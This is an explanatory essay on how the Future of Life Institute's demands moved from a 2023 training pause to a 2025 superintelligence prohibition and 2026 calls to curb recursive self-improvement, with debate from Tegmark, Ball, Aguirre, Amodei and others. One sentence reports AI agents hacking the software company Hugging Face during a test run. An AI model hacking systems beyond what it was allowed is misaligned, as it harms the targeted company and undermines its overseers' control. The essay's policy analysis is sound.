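Tegmark would sort AI into tiers, as regulators do with drugs. Translation software would face almost no requirements, while the makers of a very powerful system would have to show they could control it. He thought nobody could yet do this for superintelligence, and that the race to build it would therefore slow down while everything else flourished. He would be happy to start with a single light requirement, that makers present a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government.

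Ball replied that this was no longer a ban on superintelligence. It was a licensing regime, and Tegmark more or less agreed. Ball then explained what he disliked about licensing:

- **Proof.** Nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They check specific facts about its parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and AI has no agreed list of such facts.
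- **Politics.** AI can do so many things that the regulator's remit would keep growing. Ball said he would not be worried if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model might take over the world. But a board of union representatives and other interested parties might block a very good model because it would displace workers.
- **Rigidity.** The FDA tests drugs on large populations, which suits diseases that are much the same in everyone. Cancer turns out to differ from patient to patient, and the system is now very hard to change.

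Tegmark conceded that the process could get very political. His only answer on proof was that it was the companies' job to work out how to make the case.

Definitions are also still a problem, because somebody has to decide which systems belong in the top tier, just as the FDA has to decide what a drug is. Ball mentioned a company that sells genetically engineered bacteria for people to brush onto their teeth. According to him, the company did not need FDA approval because the law treats the bacteria as a probiotic.

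The FDA comparison has another problem, which neither Tegmark nor Ball raised. The FDA lets companies invent a drug and test it on volunteers before approval. The statement would prohibit development itself, so tests like those the FDA relies on could not take place. Nuclear reactors are a better model for what FLI asked for, since a company needs permission before it builds one. Ball correctly noted at the end of the debate that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement as written.

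Ball supports some regulation. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but changed his mind about the danger in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that models could reason through problems in biology and hacking. He then supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He wants evidence that connects a particular ability to a particular harm. In general, he would let a technology spread, deal with harms through lawsuits, and base standards on experience. Tegmark thought this approach had worked well for cars and fire but would not work for hydrogen bombs, where even one mistake is unacceptable. Ball accepted that lawsuits are no use against the worst outcomes, because no company could pay the damages.

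Shapira concluded that the two men disagreed entirely because they differ on how likely doom is, and that they would want similar policies if both put it at 25%. That is mostly right, but Ball's worry that a licensing body would hand power to a small elite doesn't depend on his 0.01% estimate of doom. Someone who thought extinction quite likely could share that worry.

### Vague on purpose

An OpenAI employee who declined to sign, but encouraged colleagues who wanted to sign to do so, thought the statement was too vague to make into good law. There is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of working on superintelligence as opposed to AI in general. The employee also expected a prohibition to push companies and countries into developing AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety.

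Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was "a feature". People agreed that there should be laws against child pornography before experts defined "child" or "pornography", and he thinks it makes sense for political will to come before legal wording here too. He also gave the example of child labour, and Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Child labour also differs from superintelligence in that campaigners could point to children in factories, so everyone knew the central cases, whereas nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

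Tegmark's reply is a decent defence of signing a one-sentence statement, but it doesn't address secrecy, which would be a problem even under a well-drafted law. In 2023 FLI at least asked for a pause that outsiders could verify.

### Who signed and who objected

The signatories were much more politically mixed than the pause letter's. Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed again. Geoffrey Hinton joined them, along with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, Prince Harry and Meghan. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed, but the chief executive of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI did, according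 to The Cognitive Revolution.

People signed the 2025 statement for different reasons, as they had the 2023 letter. Tegmark told Ball that Mullen was worried about losing control, which he saw as a threat to national security. Bannon disliked the idea of workers living on handouts from the state or a technology company. Some of the religious leaders objected to what people in San Francisco jokingly call the "sand god", because they already had a God. Ball saw this variety as a weakness, since people with such different worries would want very different laws. But the differences hardly matter for creating common knowledge, and with only one sentence to agree to, signatories had less to accept reluctantly.

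Zvi recorded 32,214 signatures within days of the launch, more than the pause letter's 31,810. FLI's page for the statement has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. Other totals given in 2026 go up to about 134,000, so it's hard to say how much the number has grown.

The press focused on the celebrity signatories. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, presented the statement as a call for AI laboratories to halt their pursuit of superintelligence, although FLI had not addressed it to them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticisms and called it a "Stop AI" letter. He misread the statement, which would not prohibit ordinary AI. Zvi added that Krishnan did not expect even AGI soon, and that, if so, a sensible version of the prohibition would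 stop nothing for years. Krishnan also asked what supporters of the statement wanted to happen, and Zvi credited him in *AI 140 trying to hold the line* with asking some of the right questions.

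## Why FLI changed its demand, and what it has asked for since

FLI's two demands have little in common beyond the idea that somebody should stop.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | Nobody named |
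| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term |
| What ends it | No test given | Scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and strong public buy-in |
| What stays allowed | Existing models, and new ones up to GPT-4's level | Everything short of superintelligence |

The second demand places less restriction on the next training run, but it would make laboratories give up pursuing superintelligence, which several of them openly do. FLI's leaders explained parts of this change between March 2024 and October 2025, but the reasons for the rest are guesswork.

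### What FLI's leaders said

On the pause letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". In 2023 FLI had guessed that the heads of the laboratories would like a pause if they could all stop together. Aguirre now thought they had shown that they were mainly committed to speed and competitive advantage, and he concluded that "safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside". He closed by appealing to lawmakers.

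He welcomed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and the declaration 28 countries signed at the British summit, but thought the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. He repeated many of the letter's other requests, including audited safety protocols, liability and public money for safety research, and added cybersecurity standards, but did not ask again for a six-month pause.

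Aguirre also tried to win over people who want AI's benefits. He argued that aviation regulators made flying safe and therefore popular, whereas the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island effectively shut down the American nuclear industry, and that a similar disaster would do the same to AI. Opponents of regulation also tend to cite nuclear power, but as an industry that rules made too expensive.

A year later, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, set out what he wanted in place of the race. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so nobody can reliably predict what the system will do. He thinks people can manage this unpredictability as long as the system is limited. It might be brilliant at one thing, general but constantly supervised, or independent within a small domain. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or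 above the level of the most capable humans. Humans are so effective because they combine all three, and a machine that did so could replace them wholesale.

Aguirre thinks this would be dangerous even if AGI did what its makers wanted. A few companies could absorb much of the economy, far more people could make weapons of mass destruction, and a country that saw a rival about to get AGI might go to war to prevent it. He also doubts that the makers would stay in control, and asks how we can control "something that we can neither understand nor predict". Understanding isn't always necessary, since doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they don't understand, but those drugs have been tested on many patients and don't have goals.

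He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computation they use, both to train models and to run them.
- Laws, and security features built into the chips, would cap both amounts.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were not careless. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt.
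- Regulation would come in tiers, and developers of the most dangerous systems would have to give guarantees of safety before building them.

A cap on the computation used to run models, as well as to train them, would cover some models that a GPT-4 threshold misses, such as small ones that do a lot of computation while answering.

That leaves Tool AI, Aguirre's term for systems that may be extremely capable but stay under human control because they don't combine all three properties. He expects tools to deliver the medical and scientific benefits that people want from AGI. The boundary has become harder to draw since he wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work went from early chatbots that supplied short pieces of code for people to copy to agents that write and edit whole files on their own. The models were already general, and they gradually became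 more autonomous. A regulator would have to decide how much autonomy a system can have and still count as a tool.

Aguirre did not rule out going further one day, but he wrote that humanity should do so only once it understood such systems scientifically and could govern them, and only by a deliberate decision of "humanity as a whole". The two conditions in the October statement look like a short version of this. But he also wanted to stop AGI, and the statement mentions only superintelligence. Leaving AGI out presumably made the statement easier to sign.

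### Two camps

Max Tegmark gave another reason in the week of the launch. He wrote that people who call themselves part of the AI safety community had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think someone will build it anyway and want that to be their own company or country. Camp B wants nobody to race. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, as had many people in Camp B, so signing it did not show which camp someone was in. Tegmark said a key goal of the new statement was to make the difference visible.

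He personally offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies, and none of them signed. If he counted xAI among those companies, Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was one of those who declined.

Tegmark didn't think a person's employer determined whether they would sign. Someone at a leading company had told Tegmark he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Tegmark therefore invited employees to email him a promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did, so that nobody had to go first. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement thought such fears were unfounded, at least at OpenAI.

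*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post by a researcher who shares Tegmark's pessimism, argues that it is better to distinguish two plans than to divide people into camps. Plan 1 is an international agreement to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can support both. The researcher thinks Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who have more hope for Plan 2 should expect extra effort to do more good on Plan 1. The post gives no figures to support this.

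Another critic complained that Tegmark had missed their position, which fits either both camps or neither. They wanted global coordination and also safety work suited to a world that is rushing to build AI, and they didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone.

The plans do conflict in one place. Safety researchers at a leading laboratory may help it move faster, and somebody who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want their own side to win it. Some of Tegmark's defenders thought this conflict was the main issue, and that a vague alliance had been hiding it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* warned instead that asking "which side are you on?" might push sincere researchers at the companies closer to colleagues who mainly want the status of building superintelligence first. People might also come to treat support for an international halt as a sign of belonging to the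 other group.

Tegmark was right that signing the 2023 statement didn't show whether a person was willing to stop. But refusing to sign the 2025 statement doesn't show much about that either. Some people refused because they distrusted the public buy-in condition or feared that a ban would drive development underground, and a person can hold either objection without favoring a race. Tegmark also claimed that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding rules. That claim has held up poorly, since by November 2026 Dario Amodei was asking Congress for binding rules while rejecting a pause.

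### What others can infer

One obvious reason for the change is that the voluntary pause failed, and Aguirre comes close to giving this reason in his review. A more speculative reason is that the GPT-4 threshold had become outdated. By 2025, so many models had been trained with more compute than GPT-4 that FLI could hardly have reissued the 2023 text. A definition based on what a system can do doesn't go out of date in the same way, but it is much harder to apply before anyone has built the system.

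FLI probably also wanted people to see it as supporting useful AI. It opened the 2025 statement by welcoming AI tools, and Aguirre had spent much of his essay on them. Opponents had used the pause letter to mock anyone worried about AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained. The new wording had limited effect, since a White House adviser still called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

### From superintelligence to self-improvement

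FLI kept the prohibition in 2026 but made it part of a much longer list. In January it gathered unions, churches, and conservative and progressive groups in New Orleans to ratify 33 principles, which it released on 4 March. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the October 2025 demand in slightly weaker words. It requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, whereas the October statement used the stricter "will be done". The word "until" also suggests that the ban ends once both conditions are met, which the earlier "not lifted before" did not. FLI may not have intended either change, and signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles.

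Most of the other principles concern more immediate problems, such as chatbots that exploit children, monopolies and AI that poses as human. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, Ralph Nader and several people who had signed the superintelligence statement. FLI also launched an advertising campaign in five states, costing up to $8 million. "Race-to-replace" became FLI's standard phrase for what the companies are doing, and it covers lost jobs as well as extinction.

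A poll published on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that 69% of Americans agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. The 69% is higher than the 64% in FLI's October 2025 poll, but the polls used different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that support grew.

One principle forbids designing AI systems so that they can "autonomously self-improve", and by the autumn this ban had become central to FLI's demands. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. It was no longer hypothetical. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that if AI could fully build its own successors, humans might be more likely to lose control of it. FLI responded in June that a "runaway to superintelligence" was approaching.

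World leaders met at the United Nations that September, after a summer in which AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to do four things at once:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable both before developing it and before releasing it
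- make the companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
- shut companies out of the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements

This is much more like a draft law than the 2025 statement. It specifies who should act and includes a penalty that a single country can impose without a treaty. Its third item also applies to work that laboratories are already doing, so governments don't have to recognise a superintelligence before they act. They would still have to decide what counts as using AI to improve AI. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in the code that trains the next Claude is doing so, and FLI surely doesn't want to prosecute that engineer's boss. The declaration's word "autonomously" would exempt the engineer, but Aguirre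 left it out in September.

Four days later, FLI asked for something slightly different. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), FLI's director of policy, called on countries to press companies to "limit the use" of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He credited the wording to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. A limit is easier to get than a halt, and the condition resembles the scientific one in the 2025 statement. Brakel also wanted governments to pay for hardware that can verify what chips are doing, which would make it possible to check compliance with a future deal between China and the United States.

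### Slower, but not stopped

By then the industry had its own proposals for slowing down. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when it should be used.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI's capabilities improve so that work on the risks could keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast. He wanted evaluators inside the companies to have access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

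Unlike a pause, pacing means choosing how fast to go and slowing down when institutions can't keep up, as Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He says that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice.

Amodei gave part of an answer on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The point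 about authoritarian states is almost exactly what Tegmark said Camp A would argue.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is also delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Of these proposals, this delay is closest to what FLI asked for in 2023, but it is about a quarter as long and involves only one company.

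In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days close to worthless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no use and "you need to stop the car!" He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, two to three times the pause requested in 2023. Even that is an upper limit on the delay, because the previous model can keep helping with research during each wait.

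FLI and Amodei now agree on more than their language suggests. Both want laws, outside access to the laboratories and some restraint on self-improvement. Brakel called the on-site inspectors that Amodei and Altman had proposed, and world leaders' calls for an international institution, "excellent first steps". But he insisted that governments must not give the companies a liability shield in return. Liability isn't among the five principles that Amodei listed in November. FLI wants self-improvement to stop until it is safe, whereas Amodei would let it continue after a wait.

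### Who backed the slowdown, and who objected

Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Demis Hassabis backed it too. Musk endorsed a six-month halt in 2023 and a general slowdown in 2026, and ran one of the competing AI companies for most of the time between. President Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

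On 29 September Trump published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The accord is unrelated to the prohibition FLI called for. Its commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei said the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

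Amodei's request for legislation got a worse reception, which Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described as chilly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal came from the head of the leading company. Both critics were suspicious of Amodei's motives, but Karpf's objection supports stricter outside rules, while Sacks's supports having none.

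The most detailed criticism came from people who want to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction (Lifland, 2026). But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic speed limit can't be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Tegmark's two camps leave out people like Lifland, who want to stop the race but also have a plan for running it.

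Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The assertion matters because Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and FLI therefore agree that a laboratory should stop in some circumstances. But FLI puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Amodei in effect puts it on those who want to stop.

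There is little evidence that FLI influenced any of these proposals. Tegmark's direct approach to the chief executives failed, and Amodei attributes his change of mind in part to how fast AI had advanced since about the summer of 2026. Pressure also came from within the industry. The employees had published their letter six weeks before Amodei's September essay, and a few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". FLI had spent three years making it easier to say such things in public, which may have helped, but nobody can measure how much.
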